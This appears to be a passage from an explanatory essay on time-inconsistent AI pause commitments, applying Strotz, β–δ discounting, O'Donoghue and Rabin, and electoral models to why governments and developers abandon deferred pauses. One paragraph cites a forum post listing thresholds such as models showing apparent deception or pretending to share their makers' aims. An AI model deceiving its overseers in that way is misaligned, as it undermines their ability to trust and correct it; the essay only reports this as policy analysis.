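# Political short-termism, present bias and time-inconsistent AI safety commitments

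## What a time-inconsistent promise is

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the people who made it judged it best when they made it but no longer judge it best when they have to carry it out, even though they have learned nothing unforeseen in between. Suppose a government announces that in two years it will pause frontier AI training, the training of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Given everything they know, ministers believe that a pause at that date would be better than no pause. Two years later, the models are about as capable and risky as the ministers expected, but the ministers now think it better not to pause, and they decline to do so.

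Economists and philosophers usually illustrate time inconsistency with saving, overeating or giving up smoking. It matters for AI policy because many safety proposals are deferred pauses, decisions now to stop or slow specified AI development at a later date or once a condition is met. Announcing a deferred pause requires almost no immediate sacrifice, which suits politicians who face voters every few years and companies that face investors every quarter. The sacrifice falls to whoever is in charge when the pause is due. But governments and companies also break promises for reasons other than time inconsistency. The reason affects the remedy, since binding a government to its promise makes little sense if it would have changed course for a good reason.

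### Discounting at a constant rate

Discounting means giving a gain or loss less weight the later it comes. The discount factor, δ (delta), is the weight between 0 and 1 that a decision-maker gives to something one period from now, relative to the same thing now. With a δ of 0.9 per year, a loss of 100 counts as 90 today if it comes next year and 81 if it comes the year after. Constant-rate discounting, also called exponential discounting, applies the same δ to every step, so the weights are 1, δ, δ², δ³ and so on.

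Suppose the pause would cost the country 10 units of lost output in year two and bring it 12 units of reduced risk in year three. With δ at 0.9, the government's sums look like this:

- Judged today: (0.9² × −10) + (0.9³ × 12) = −8.10 + 8.75 = +0.65
- Judged in year two: −10 + (0.9 × 12) = −10 + 10.80 = +0.80

The pause comes out ahead both times because the passing of two years divides the whole sum by 0.9², which changes its size but not its sign. A less patient government with a δ of 0.8 would get −0.26 today and −0.40 in year two, so it would never have announced the pause. Impatience alone can therefore explain why a government promises too little, but not why it promises a pause and then refuses one. That reversal requires the weight of year three relative to year two to change as year two approaches. A decision-maker is time-consistent if its ranking of two dated options does not depend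 on when it ranks them.

### Strotz and the plans that people abandon

The modern theory starts with the economist Robert Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). Strotz imagined a person who chooses the best spending plan for the years ahead but can reconsider it later, and he asked whether that person would keep to the plan even if every expectation behind it proved right. He concluded that the person generally would not. Leaving risk aside, and assuming that the weight on a future date depends on its distance from the present, he proved that a person who continually reconsiders a plan will keep to it only if the discount rate is constant. In this case, which he called harmony, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so a person who divided his spending between those two years in 1956 has no reason to change that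 division in 1957.

Plans can become inconsistent over time when people value a future event according to how far away it is. Strotz might look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday or because the day is near. The birthday carries the same weight whenever he thinks about it during the year. The weight he gives to nearness grows as the day approaches, and unless it grows at a constant rate, he will not stick to his plans. He saw no reason why people should naturally discount the future at a constant rate, and supposed that most are born overvaluing whatever is close at hand, a pattern now known as present bias.

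Strotz describes two strategies for a person who foresees the reversal. One is precommitment, which means binding oneself by removing the later option or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz, for example, took his own salary in twelve instalments rather than nine, though this meant forgoing interest. The other is consistent planning, which means giving up the ideal plan and choosing the best one that the person will actually follow. For the government in the example, precommitment might mean a statute with penalties that ministers cannot easily waive, while consistent planning might mean announcing a shorter or cheaper pause that it expects to carry out. Later writers call decision-makers who foresee the reversal sophisticated and those who do not naive. A naive government uses neither strategy because it does not expect to change course.

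Strotz was more puzzled by how rarely people bind themselves than by the fact that they do it at all. He thought uncertainty explained it, because people who do not know what they will want, or what will be possible, give something up to keep their options open. He was also unsure whose wishes should prevail. He wrote that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals", and nothing in the theory gives the self who planned more authority than the self who has to comply. He tentatively suggested trusting people's judgement about future dates as long as none of those dates is close. That favours the minister who announces the pause over the one who must impose it, but Strotz offered it only as a practical hunch.

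### Four reasons for a broken promise

New information is the most respectable reason for a government to abandon a planned pause in AI development. If a government plans a pause because it expects dangerous models, and tests then come back reassuring, continuing development is consistent with its original intention. Its full plan was to pause if the models looked dangerous, but its announcement left out that condition.

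Preferences can also change just because time passes. The facts are as expected, but the drawbacks of pausing, which looked modest two years ahead, seem larger now that the pause is due. Strotz described this case, and it is the central one for present bias. It counts as time inconsistency because anyone who knew how the decision-maker discounts the future could have predicted the change from the start. A wholly unpredictable change of values is more like new information.

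A change in someone's strategic situation can give them reason to break a promise even when their preferences stay the same. Some promises pay off because other people believe them, and the payoff arrives before the promise has to be kept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) illustrates this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon there is nothing to gain from drinking, and a person who sees this will struggle even to form the intention. Philosophers disagree about whether drinking would then be rational. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold that someone who did well to adopt a plan should carry it out, even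 if that means drinking the toxin. Others think that any theory with this result is mistaken.

Rival states can face a similar problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a 36-month AI pause between two countries, using payoffs that are illustrative rather than estimated. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race, but a country that continues while the other pauses gets 3.2. Each government therefore has good reason to promise a pause so that the other will pause too. Once the other has stopped, each has reason to continue, unless monitoring and the threat of a restart remove the extra gain. This happens even though neither government has new information or different values. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made this kind of inconsistency central to the theory of economic policy in 1977. A government that abandons a pause because a rival makes a surprise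 breakthrough is responding to new information, which is a separate category.

Lastly, the government may never have meant its promise. An insincere government preferred no pause when it announced one and still prefers no pause now, so its preferences are consistent, but its promise misrepresented them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which asks how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use an overwhelming AI advantage against them, distinguishes a commitment, which is a pledge about a future action, from a credible commitment, which adversaries believe. A time-inconsistent promise and an insincere one may be equally hard to believe, but only the sincere promiser wants to be held to the promise.

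### How an observer might tell them apart

A broken promise alone does little to prove time inconsistency. In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, about half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about a fifth did when they were unexpectedly allowed to choose again on the day. Researchers have often cited this result as a standard example of a preference reversal. But Strack and Taubinsky proved in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (2026) that data from choices of this kind rule out a time-consistent chooser only if the later ranking is always the opposite of the earlier one. Otherwise, people could have changed their choices because they learned something during the week, such as how hungry they would be.

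Their reconstruction of the snack figures also applies to a pause. Suppose a government sees a one-in-five chance that models in two years will be dangerous enough to make a pause worth 5 units, and a four-in-five chance that a pause will be worth −1 unit. On average the pause is worth (0.2 × 5) − (0.8 × 1) = +0.2, so the government plans it. When the date comes, the government knows which case it is in, and four times out of five it drops the plan, although it has been time-consistent throughout. The test requires the full spread of cases, but an observer of a real government sees only one pause and one date.

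Richer data do not necessarily help. In the working paper, Strack and Taubinsky (2021) took a stylised worker who plans to split a task equally between two periods but, when the work begins, does on average 45 per cent in the earlier one. They fitted this behaviour exactly under fourteen combinations of assumptions about what the worker learns, when, and how steeply the burden of effort rises. The implied measure of present bias, which equals 1 when there is none, ranged from 0.15 (an extreme bias towards the present) to 8.17 (an extreme bias towards the future). Their solution is to measure both choices against something whose value to the chooser does not change between the two dates, such as money far in the future. This is feasible in a laboratory, but it is hard to see who would do it with a cabinet.

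Genuine inconsistency does not always come from present bias. In *Time Consistency* (2015), Halevy asked students at the University of British Columbia to choose between a payment and a slightly different one a week later, first with the earlier payment due immediately and then with it due in four or five weeks. He asked them again when those weeks had passed. At least half kept their earlier ranking. About half of the others had shown no special impatience for immediate money in the first session, so present bias could not have predicted their change of mind. Halevy suggests that some had not foreseen how much they would need the cash. Casari and Dragone (2015) recorded people's plans and followed them over several dates. They found widespread reversals that neither constant-rate discounting nor hyperbolic discounting, the standard model of present bias, could explain, as well as a demand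 for flexibility.

Some clues can still suggest why a government declined to pause, though none is decisive. If it published its forecast of the risk at the start and the risk turned out as forecast or worse, good news about safety cannot be the explanation, though news about costs might be. A government that declines and immediately promises a pause for two years later looks present-biased, and Strotz noted how familiar sentences beginning "I resolve, starting next" are. A government that had learned the pause was pointless would have no reason to reschedule it. If the strategic situation is the cause, the refusal should depend on what the rival has done, and a pause that both sides carry out in inspected steps should hold up better than one based on a single exchange of promises.

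Insincerity is the hardest to establish. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes costly signals, which a bluffer would not want to send, and foreclosure guarantees, which make the forbidden action difficult or impossible. A government that accepts either gives some evidence that it is sincere. Refusal is much weaker evidence of insincerity, because a naive government sees no need for these measures and a cautious one may want room to respond to new information.

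### Three forms of AI promise

When someone refuses to keep a promise, how much an observer can learn from the refusal depends on how the promise was worded. A promise can set a date, for example by requiring that training above a stated scale stop on 1 January two years from now. Everyone can then see whether it stopped. But the date stays the same whatever the models turn out to be like, so anyone who wants to escape the duty can appeal to new information, sometimes justifiably.

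An if-then commitment is a promise that applies only under a stated condition. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) set out the basic form: if an AI model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place. Holden Karnofsky (2024), writing for Carnegie later that year, made explicit that deployment must be delayed if necessary. This form already allows for the most likely kind of news, that the models are less dangerous than people feared, because the commitment then requires nothing. But it does not remove time inconsistency. Shefrin (2025), in a survey of the economics of changing minds, describes people who repeatedly put a task off until tomorrow, and also people who make contingency plans about risk and abandon them as the contingencies unfold. An if-then commitment can fail in the second way, while a duty with a set date can fail in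 the first. The objection to the treaty of if-then commitments in *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* is much the same: signatories would race to the brink and hope that they could still stop there.

It also matters who sets the condition, and when. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines commitments a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as halting development if a model showed apparent deception or pretended to share its makers' aims. It argues that models have since done, or nearly done, everything on such a list, and that nobody paused. The list is not evidence of a broken promise, because no company signed it and it was written with hindsight. But it does show how easily a threshold that sounds alarming in advance can seem ordinary to people who have already reached it, which is a good reason to write thresholds down early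 and in measurable terms.

An open-ended pledge to slow down names no date or condition. In September 2026, major developers gave open-ended support of this kind to a call for slower frontier development, as White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Such a pledge may be sincere, but no one could ever show that the promiser had broken it.

Actual promises often mix forms, such as a date and a condition. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Anthropic moved the start of its next model's main training run from November 2026 to January and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. The date sets the earliest end of the delay, and Anthropic itself judges whether the condition is met. Unlike a deferred pause, this delay began at once, so the people who announced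 it bore the burden themselves.

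## How present bias reverses a plan to pause AI later

Present bias reduces the weight of everything that is not immediate. This does little harm while a planned pause is still some way off, because its drawbacks and benefits both lie in the future. Once the pause is due, its drawbacks are immediate and get full weight, but its benefits are still in the future and get less. A government that thought the pause worthwhile when planning it can therefore think it a mistake when the date arrives.

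Economists usually describe this pattern with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, also known as the β–δ model. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced it in 1968 to study how much each generation saves for the next, and David Laibson applied it to individual decisions in 1997. The model keeps the discount factor δ, which applies again with every period of delay, and adds a second factor, β (beta), which applies once to everything after the present period. If a decision-maker gets u₀ now, u₁ next period, u₂ the period after and so on, the total is worth

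u₀ + βδu₁ + βδ²u₂ + βδ³u₃ + …

When β equals 1, the discount rate is constant. With a β of 0.6 and a δ of 0.95, the weights are 1, 0.57, 0.54, 0.51 and so on. Delaying a cost from now to the next period cuts its weight by 43 per cent, while each further period of delay cuts the remaining weight by only 5 per cent.

A present-biased government may still care a lot about the distant future. *Present bias*, a chapter of an online textbook on behavioural economics, compares a present-biased person with β = 0.75 and δ = 0.9 to a constant-rate discounter with δ = 0.75. The present-biased person gives less weight to the next period (0.675 against 0.75) but more to every period after that (0.32 against 0.10 eight periods ahead), but only the present-biased person is liable to abandon a plan when its date comes.

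### When the plan reverses

Suppose a pause costs c in the period when it happens and brings a benefit b one period later. One period in advance, the government gives the cost a weight of βδ and the benefit a weight of βδ², so it values the pause at βδ(−c + δb). Because β multiplies both the cost and the benefit, it cannot change the sign of the sum, so the government plans the pause if c is less than δb.

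On the day, the pause is worth −c + βδb. Now β reduces only the benefit, and the government goes ahead only if c is less than βδb. It therefore plans the pause and then declines it whenever

βδb < c < δb

If the pause costs less than βδb, the government carries it out as planned, and if it costs more than δb, the government never plans it.

Take a government with a β of 0.6 and a δ of 0.95, and a pause that costs 10 and brings a benefit of 14:

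- Judged one period ahead: 0.6 × 0.95 × (−10 + 0.95 × 14) = 0.57 × 3.3 = +1.88
- Judged on the day: −10 + (0.6 × 0.95 × 14) = −10 + 7.98 = −2.02

The government has learned nothing about AI between the two calculations, and its β and δ are the same in both. Someone tracking how it valued the pause would not have expected the reversal. The government values the pause at +1.53 five periods ahead, and this value rises slowly to +1.88 as the date approaches, then falls to −2.02 in the final step. A sophisticated government would calculate the −2.02 in advance and look for a way to bind itself, such as an immediate penalty of slightly more than 2.02 for declining to pause.

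In this example, the plan reverses only if β is below about 0.75, which is the cost of 10 divided by the discounted benefit of 13.3. The same calculation gives the threshold for any pause of this form. If the discounted benefit is twice the cost, the plan reverses only if β is below 0.5, but if the benefit exceeds the cost by just 5 per cent, a β of 0.95 is enough. Present bias therefore mainly threatens pauses whose discounted benefit is not much larger than their cost.

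### Putting the pause off again and again

In the case discussed so far, the government has one opportunity to pause. In practice, it can often tell itself that it will pause next year instead. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) studied someone who must do a task exactly once within a fixed number of periods and in each period can only choose whether to do it now or wait. In their example, a person has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that week's film. The films get better each week, and the person values them at 3, 5, 8 and 13.

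The same numbers can also apply to a pause that a government must carry out in one of four years. The pause brings the same benefit whenever it happens, but its cost rises as businesses come to depend on newer models. The government has a β of 1/2 and, to keep the sums simple, a δ of 1. Each year it compares the full cost of pausing now with the cost of pausing next year, which it counts at half its true value.

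| Year | Cost of pausing now | How next year's cost feels now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 13 | no next year |

A time-consistent government pauses in year 1, when the cost is lowest. A naive government with this present bias waits in year 1 because it expects to pause in year 2, which seems less costly. It makes the same comparison in years 2 and 3, and finally pauses in year 4 at a cost of 13, having sincerely meant each time to pause the following year. Strotz's problem of whose wishes should prevail hardly arises here, because even the biased government of year 1 would have paused immediately at a cost of 3 if it had known that it would otherwise wait until year 4, which would have felt like a cost of 6.5.

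A sophisticated government works backwards. It knows that in year 3 it would wait, because 6.5 is less than 8. Waiting in year 2 would therefore mean pausing in year 4. From year 2, that feels like 6.5, while pausing immediately feels like 5, so it will prefer to pause in year 2. Knowing this, it waits in year 1 and pauses in year 2. Foresight limits the delay to one year, although the government is still present-biased.

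Partial foresight may not help at all. In the lecture slides *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, Sarver (2024) reworks the example for people who know they will be present-biased but underestimate how much. If someone's β is 0.5 but they expect it to be 0.625 or higher in future, they still wait until the last period. A government could thus foresee three-quarters of its future bias and delay as long as one that foresaw none. If it expected a β slightly below 0.625, it would pause in year 1, because it would fear that it might otherwise wait until year 3. An even more accurate forecast would move the pause to year 2.

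These results assume that something forces the government to pause by year 4, but few proposals for an AI pause include such a requirement. Suppose the benefit is 20 and nothing forces the government to pause. The naive government again waits for three years, each year planning to pause in the next. In year 4 the benefit feels like 10 and the cost is 13, so it never pauses, even though the benefit would have exceeded the cost in any of the four years. The sophisticated government now pauses in year 1. It foresees that if it waits, it will not pause until year 3, and pausing now feels worth 7, while pausing in year 3 feels worth only 6.

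Even a small present bias can make delay costly. With a constant benefit and a δ of 1, a naive government prefers to wait one more period whenever the next period's cost is less than 1/β times the present cost. A government with a β of 0.9 will therefore keep waiting if the cost rises by up to 11 per cent per period. If the cost starts at 3 and grows by 10 per cent per period, the government waits every time, and the cost passes 13 after 16 periods. O'Donoghue and Rabin showed that when costs are immediate, even a very small present bias can severely harm naive people but does little harm to sophisticated ones.

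Present bias can reverse a plan even if the effort it requires never grows. In *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Albers and Kraft, 2017), a student can pass a course by giving one presentation, which takes 3 units of effort, or by handing in homework every week, which takes 1 unit each time. Her β is 1/3, so she counts future effort at a third of its actual amount. Doing the homework this week and the presentation next week therefore feels like 1 + (3 × 1/3) = 2 units, less than the 3 for presenting now. She reasons the same way every week, and in a ten-week course she spends 10 units of effort when 3 would have been enough. A developer could fall into a similar pattern if it added temporary safeguards each quarter while always planning to stop and fix the underlying problem in the next.

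### Launching a system too early

Launching an AI system often has the opposite structure to pausing, since the reward comes immediately and any harm comes later. Present bias then makes people act too soon. O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate this by giving their filmgoer a single ticket for one of the four films, now worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. A person without present bias waits for the last and best film. A naive person with a β of 1/2 expects to do that too, but gives in and sees the third. A sophisticated person sees the first and worst.

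The sophisticated person does worst because expecting to be impatient later gives them less reason to wait now. Suppose a developer can release a model in any of four quarters, and further testing raises the value of the release from 3 in the first quarter to 5, 8 and then 13. At each point, the developer values later payoffs at half their size. It knows that in the third quarter it would release for 8, because 13 a quarter later would feel like 6.5. In the second quarter, it would therefore be choosing between 5 now and 8 later, which would feel like 4, so it would release then. In the first quarter, it is choosing between 3 now and 5 later, which feels like 2.5, so it releases immediately. A manager who says that the company will never hold out until the fourth quarter may be right, and the company launches a barely tested product because of that belief. Self-knowledge shortened the delay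 before a pause, but it makes premature release more likely.

O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that people know all the rewards in advance, but developers do not know them. Grenadier and Wang (2006), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, consider an investor who can pay a fixed cost, once and irreversibly, for a project whose value fluctuates unpredictably. Waiting is useful because the value may fall, and an investor who has not yet paid can avoid the loss. A time-consistent investor therefore waits until the project is worth much more than it costs. A present-biased investor gives less weight to a payoff that a future self will collect, so keeping the option open seems less valuable. In their numerical example, the time-consistent investor waits until the project's value exceeds its cost by 1.88, while the sophisticated present-biased investor needs a margin of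 only 0.747. The naive investor's margin falls between the two.

A present-biased developer is likely to accept too thin a margin of safety when a launch is irreversible, as when a company publishes a model's weights and others copy them. It gives up the chance to learn something that would have made it hold back. However, Grenadier and Wang get this result only when the payoff comes all at once. When the payoff arrives as income over many years, present-biased investors invest later than time-consistent ones, and naive investors invest last. They pay the cost now and undervalue most of the income because it comes later. On this reasoning, present bias would hurry a launch that immediately secures a funding round and slow an expensive project that earns money gradually.

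This result is hard to apply to large AI companies for two reasons. Grenadier and Wang think individual entrepreneurs and small partnerships are more prone to time-inconsistency than firms with professional managers, though they say little research has tested this. They also point out that fear of being beaten by a competitor leads investors to act early in much the same way. A company that launches too soon may therefore be worried about its rivals rather than impatient.

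### How strong the bias is in experiments

Many experiments on present bias ask people to choose between a sum of money soon and a larger sum later. But people do not have to spend money on the day they receive it, so these choices may reveal little about when they want to enjoy its benefits. *Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015) studied choices about work instead. Participants divided tedious tasks between two dates, first in advance and then again when the earlier date arrived. Moving work to the later date at that point indicated present bias. The paper estimated a β of about 0.89 for work, but about 0.97 in a companion study with money, which found very little inconsistency. Participants who showed more present bias about work were also more likely to want an arrangement that would hold them to their earlier choice.

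Both studies used the convex time budget method. Participants split a budget between an earlier and a later date, and the researchers vary the dates and the interest rate for waiting. From these choices, the researchers can estimate β and δ together, along with how quickly extra money loses value or extra effort becomes more burdensome as the amount grows. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) gathered 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that used the method. On average, people were present-biased, but the estimates varied widely. Many studies could not rule out a β of 1, meaning no present bias, while those that could generally found present bias rather than future bias.

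The average probably overstates the bias a little, because Imai and colleagues found signs of modest selective reporting in favour of present bias. Estimates varied mainly with whether participants were choosing about money or something else, although this difference shrank once the researchers corrected for selective reporting. In the studies with money, estimates also varied with how long participants waited for the supposedly immediate payment.

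Typical laboratory values of β would not reverse the decision in the main example. With the β of 0.89 that Augenblick and colleagues estimated for work, the pause would still be worth −10 + (0.89 × 13.3) = +1.84 on the day, and the government would go ahead. It would change its mind only if the benefit were between about 10.5 and 11.8, instead of 14. A β of 0.89 would reverse the decision in the previous section's example of constant-rate discounting, which has a benefit of 12 and a δ of 0.9, because it reduces the discounted benefit from 10.8 to 9.6, less than the cost of 10. Ordinary individual present bias could therefore overturn a marginal pause, or keep a naive government postponing one whose cost rises slowly, but it cannot explain why a government would abandon a pause whose benefit is well above its cost.

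Laboratory experiments may underestimate present bias in decisions whose consequences are certain. In many experiments, participants make several choices, knowing that only one, picked at random, will count. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide about thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared the choices they made two days ahead with those made when the work was imminent. He found far greater present bias when the immediate consequence was certain. That could matter for a pause, since ministers can be fairly sure that stopping a training run will cost money at once.

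Other evidence suggests that individual present bias should affect governments less. Imai and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours substantially reduced the bias. The β–δ model does not specify how long the present lasts, but a bias that fades within hours poorly explains a decision that a cabinet discusses for weeks and whose costs unfold over months. Ministers also bear only a small part of those costs. If governments behave as though their β were 0.6, politics is the likelier reason, because elections and group decisions can create a present bias that none of the individuals involved has.

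### Apparent bias with another cause

People in an experiment may prefer money today because they doubt that the experimenter will pay them later. If they think there is a 10 per cent chance that any delayed payment will not arrive, they will behave as though β were 0.9, even if they are not present-biased. Researchers have tried to prevent this by giving participants a business card to use if a payment goes missing, and by paying part of the participation fee on each date so that both dates involve the same trouble. Imai and colleagues consider the remaining distortion minor.

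Doubt of this kind is also a poor explanation for a reversed pause. Suppose ministers see a 40 per cent chance that the benefit of a pause will never come, perhaps because a successor will cancel it. With a δ of 0.95 and no present bias, they value the pause at −2.02 on the day, as in the main example. But they would have had the same doubt when they made the plan, so they would never have announced the pause. They could change their minds only if the doubt arose or grew in the meantime, which would be new information.

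Noisy foresight is a more serious rival. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe people who care equally about all dates but see the future indistinctly. They estimate how good or bad a future event will be, know that the estimate is unreliable, and sensibly move it towards what they would expect of such events in general. The further away the event is, the less reliable the estimate and the greater the adjustment. If the expected value of such events is zero and the error variance grows in proportion to the delay, people on average behave as though they gave an event t periods away a weight of

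1 / (1 + αt)

Here α is the variance that each period of delay adds to the error, divided by how much such events vary in value. This is a hyperbolic discount function, although the people it describes have no preference for the present.

With an α of 0.5, such officials will on average drop a plan for the pause that costs 10 and brings 14. One period ahead, they see the cost as 10/1.5 = 6.67 and the benefit as 14/2 = 7, so they plan to pause. On the day, they see the full cost of 10, but the benefit is still one period away and looks like 14/1.5 = 9.33, so they decline. An outsider could easily take them for present-biased, but strictly speaking they are not time-inconsistent, because they changed their decision after gaining a clearer view of the cost.

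Gabaix and Laibson's decision-makers do not want to bind themselves, because they think their later judgement will be better informed. Binding would have saved this pause, whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks, but it would also have locked officials into plans whose benefits they had overestimated in advance. Gabaix and Laibson expect such people to act more patiently when they have experience with the kind of decision they face and more time to think about it. A government with this problem would therefore gain more from rehearsing a pause, and from working out in detail its drawbacks and the harm it would prevent, than from a penalty for changing its mind.

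## How elections and group decisions create present bias in government

A government can act as though it were present-biased even if every politician and voter discounts the future at a constant rate. Economists have described two ways this happens. Politicians who may lose office care less about future results, because someone else may be in charge by then. And when people who differ in patience decide together, their compromise can shift as a date approaches, even though none of them changes their mind. Harstad (2015), in *Investment Policy for Time-Inconsistent Discounters*, also lists more direct causes: policymakers may be present-biased themselves, and so may their voters. But typical individual bias is too weak to overturn the pause in the main example, which costs 10 and brings 14 in benefits one period later.

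### The prospect of losing office

Suppose a politician in office has the same constant discount factor δ as everyone else. She cares fully about the results of policy while she is in office, but values them at only a fraction a of their worth when she is out of it. In any future period, she will be in office with probability p. A result worth u that arrives k periods from now is therefore worth u to her with probability p and au with probability 1 − p. Today she values it at

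δᵏ[p + (1 − p)a]u

The term in square brackets is the same for every future period. It does not apply to the present, because she is certainly in office now. It therefore plays exactly the role of β in the β–δ model:

β = p + (1 − p)a

If p is 0.5 and a is 0.3, β is 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. With a δ of 0.95, she values the pause in the main example at +2.04 when it is one period away, but at −10 + (0.65 × 13.3) = −1.36 when the day comes. She therefore plans the pause and then refuses it, although she is not present-biased in her private life. If she were certain to stay in office, or cared as much about results under her opponents as under her own government, β would be 1 and she would keep to the plan. If a stays at 0.3, she needs about a 65 per cent chance of being in office in the next period to go ahead with the pause.

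The plan appeals to her only because someone else may have to carry it out. If she wins the next election, the pause will be worth −1.36 to her when it falls due. If she loses, her rival will bear the cost, which she will count as only 3, and the pause will be worth +5.65. The average of the two, discounted by one period, is +2.04. The prospect of losing office shrinks future costs as well as benefits, whereas doubt about whether the benefit will arrive shrinks only the benefit. She does learn between the two dates that she has won, but she could have foreseen that she would refuse to pause if she won. A rival with the same chances would refuse too, so the country does not pause, whoever wins.

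Furusawa and Lai (2013), in *A Theory of Government Procrastination*, derive this kind of discounting for a two-party system in which each period is one term of office. "The present" therefore lasts until the next election, long enough to cover a cabinet's decisions. A government in their model may hope that its successor will adopt a costly policy, which a merely short-sighted government would not.

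Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, credit Amador (2003), Chatterjee and Eyigungor (2016) and Harstad (2020) with the idea that political turnover makes preferences time-inconsistent. *Technology and Time Inconsistency* (Harstad, 2020) attributes such preferences to policymakers who fear losing power. Aguiar and Amador (2011) used the idea in a model of economic growth, assuming that parties prefer spending to happen while they are in office.

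### Why results matter less out of office

The argument depends on a < 1, which is not obvious for a danger as serious as the one a pause is meant to avert. Furusawa and Lai assume that a party gets an extra benefit from good results only while it governs, because sound infrastructure makes its other policies easier to carry out and contented citizens give it political capital.

Partisan disagreement is another reason governments favour the present. In *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (1990), Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini modelled two parties that alternate in power and, according to Prosperi (2015), want different public goods. An incumbent that may lose has reason to borrow and spend on its own priorities now, because some of the repayment will come from money its rival would otherwise spend. Powell (1998) describes a group of models that explain low government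 saving in much the same way. A pause resembles saving, because one government gives up output and the next decides how to use the time gained. An incumbent that wants regulators to spend that time writing safety standards will value the pause less if it expects its rival to waste the time.

Politicians can reverse their plans even if they care about the danger equally in and out of office. In Harstad and Kessler's model of environmental policy, a party dislikes pollution equally whether or not it governs, but it values public money more when it can decide how that money is spent. β has the same formula as before if *a* now stands for the value of money to a party out of office, relative to its value in office.

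Suppose a pause costs 10 in public money and prevents harm worth 9 one period later, again with a β of 0.65. Before the discount for waiting until the pause begins, the party counts the future cost as 6.5 and the benefit as 8.55, so it plans to pause. When the pause is due, it counts the cost as 10 and refuses. It would still carry out the pause in the main example, because it counts that benefit in full. The refusal is not necessarily a mistake, since the higher cost figure may be right if the public gains from what an incumbent does with the money. But if the extra value reflects corruption, as Harstad and Kessler suggest it might, the plan was better than the refusal.

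### Incumbents who tend to stay in office

A single β describes a politician only if p is the same for every future period. In practice, incumbents often have an advantage at the next election, which matters less for each election after that. Furusawa and Lai allow for this by letting a party's chance of winning depend on whether it currently governs. If each party keeps office 80 per cent of the time when it holds it, today's incumbent will be in office k terms from now with probability

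0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6ᵏ

That is 0.8 after one election, 0.68 after two and 0.61 after three, falling gradually towards 0.5. With an a of 0.3, the extra factor on future results is 0.86 for the next term, 0.78 for the second and 0.73 for the third, eventually settling near 0.65. The incumbent is still present-biased, but the drop is now spread over several terms instead of coming all at once.

The pause in the main example still goes ahead, because when it is due it is worth −10 + (0.86 × 13.3) = +1.44. Suppose instead that the benefit takes three terms to arrive but is large enough to still be worth 13.3 after ordinary discounting. The incumbent values this pause at +0.62 one term ahead but at −0.35 when it is due, and so drops it. An electoral advantage therefore protects a pause better if its benefit comes soon than if it prevents harm a decade or more away.

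In Furusawa and Lai's basic model, adopting the policy has no effect on who wins elections. When they let voters reward the party that adopts it, parties generally become more willing to adopt the policy, though the same kinds of delay remain possible.

### Waiting for the other party to pay

Foresight does not remove the problem when power alternates. Furusawa and Lai consider a policy with a single upfront cost and a benefit of 1 in every term, starting immediately. With a δ of 0.95 per term, the benefits add up to 20, so the policy is worth adopting at any cost below that. Suppose each party has an even chance of winning each election and, in the extreme case, cares nothing about results while it is out of office. By their formulas, whichever party is in office adopts the policy at once if it costs less than about 1.9, and neither ever adopts it if it costs more than 10.5.

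Between 1.9 and 10.5, each party would rather leave the job to the other, but would act if it knew the other never would. One party may then always wait for its rival to win, or both may act only some of the time. Unlike a naive government, these parties have accurate expectations, and they delay because the other party may do the job instead.

A dominant party is more willing to accept high costs because it is more likely to be in office when the benefits come. With an 80 per cent chance of governing in any term, it would accept a cost of up to 16.2 for the same policy if its rival would never adopt it. But the weaker party becomes less willing to act, so dominance can delay a low-cost policy that either of two evenly matched parties would have adopted immediately.

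Furusawa and Lai find that parties can sometimes escape complete deadlock when a policy is divisible, meaning that carrying out part of it brings part of the benefit. Each government then carries out some of what remains. Successive governments could tighten a limit on the scale of AI training in this way, but this would not work for a pause that reduces risk only if it is complete.

### The electoral calendar

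Elections also affect when governments act within a term. In *The Political Business Cycle* (1975), William Nordhaus described a government that can reduce unemployment for a while by accepting higher inflation later, and voters who judge it mainly by recent conditions. The government therefore stimulates the economy before an election and leaves the painful correction until afterwards.

The voters in Nordhaus's model never learn to see through this. Kenneth Rogoff's *Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles* (1990) showed that a similar cycle can arise when voters are rational but cannot directly observe how competent the government is. To show its competence before an election, a competent incumbent cuts taxes or spends more on things voters can see, and invests less in projects whose results they will see only later.

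Either theory suggests that governments will avoid starting a pause shortly before an election, since voters would see the lost output before they could see any harm prevented. This alone is not time inconsistency, because a government that cares about the next election from the start would schedule the pause for some time after it. The later date also appeals to the government because a rival may be in office by then, but it loses its appeal if the incumbent wins.

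### Groups whose members differ in patience

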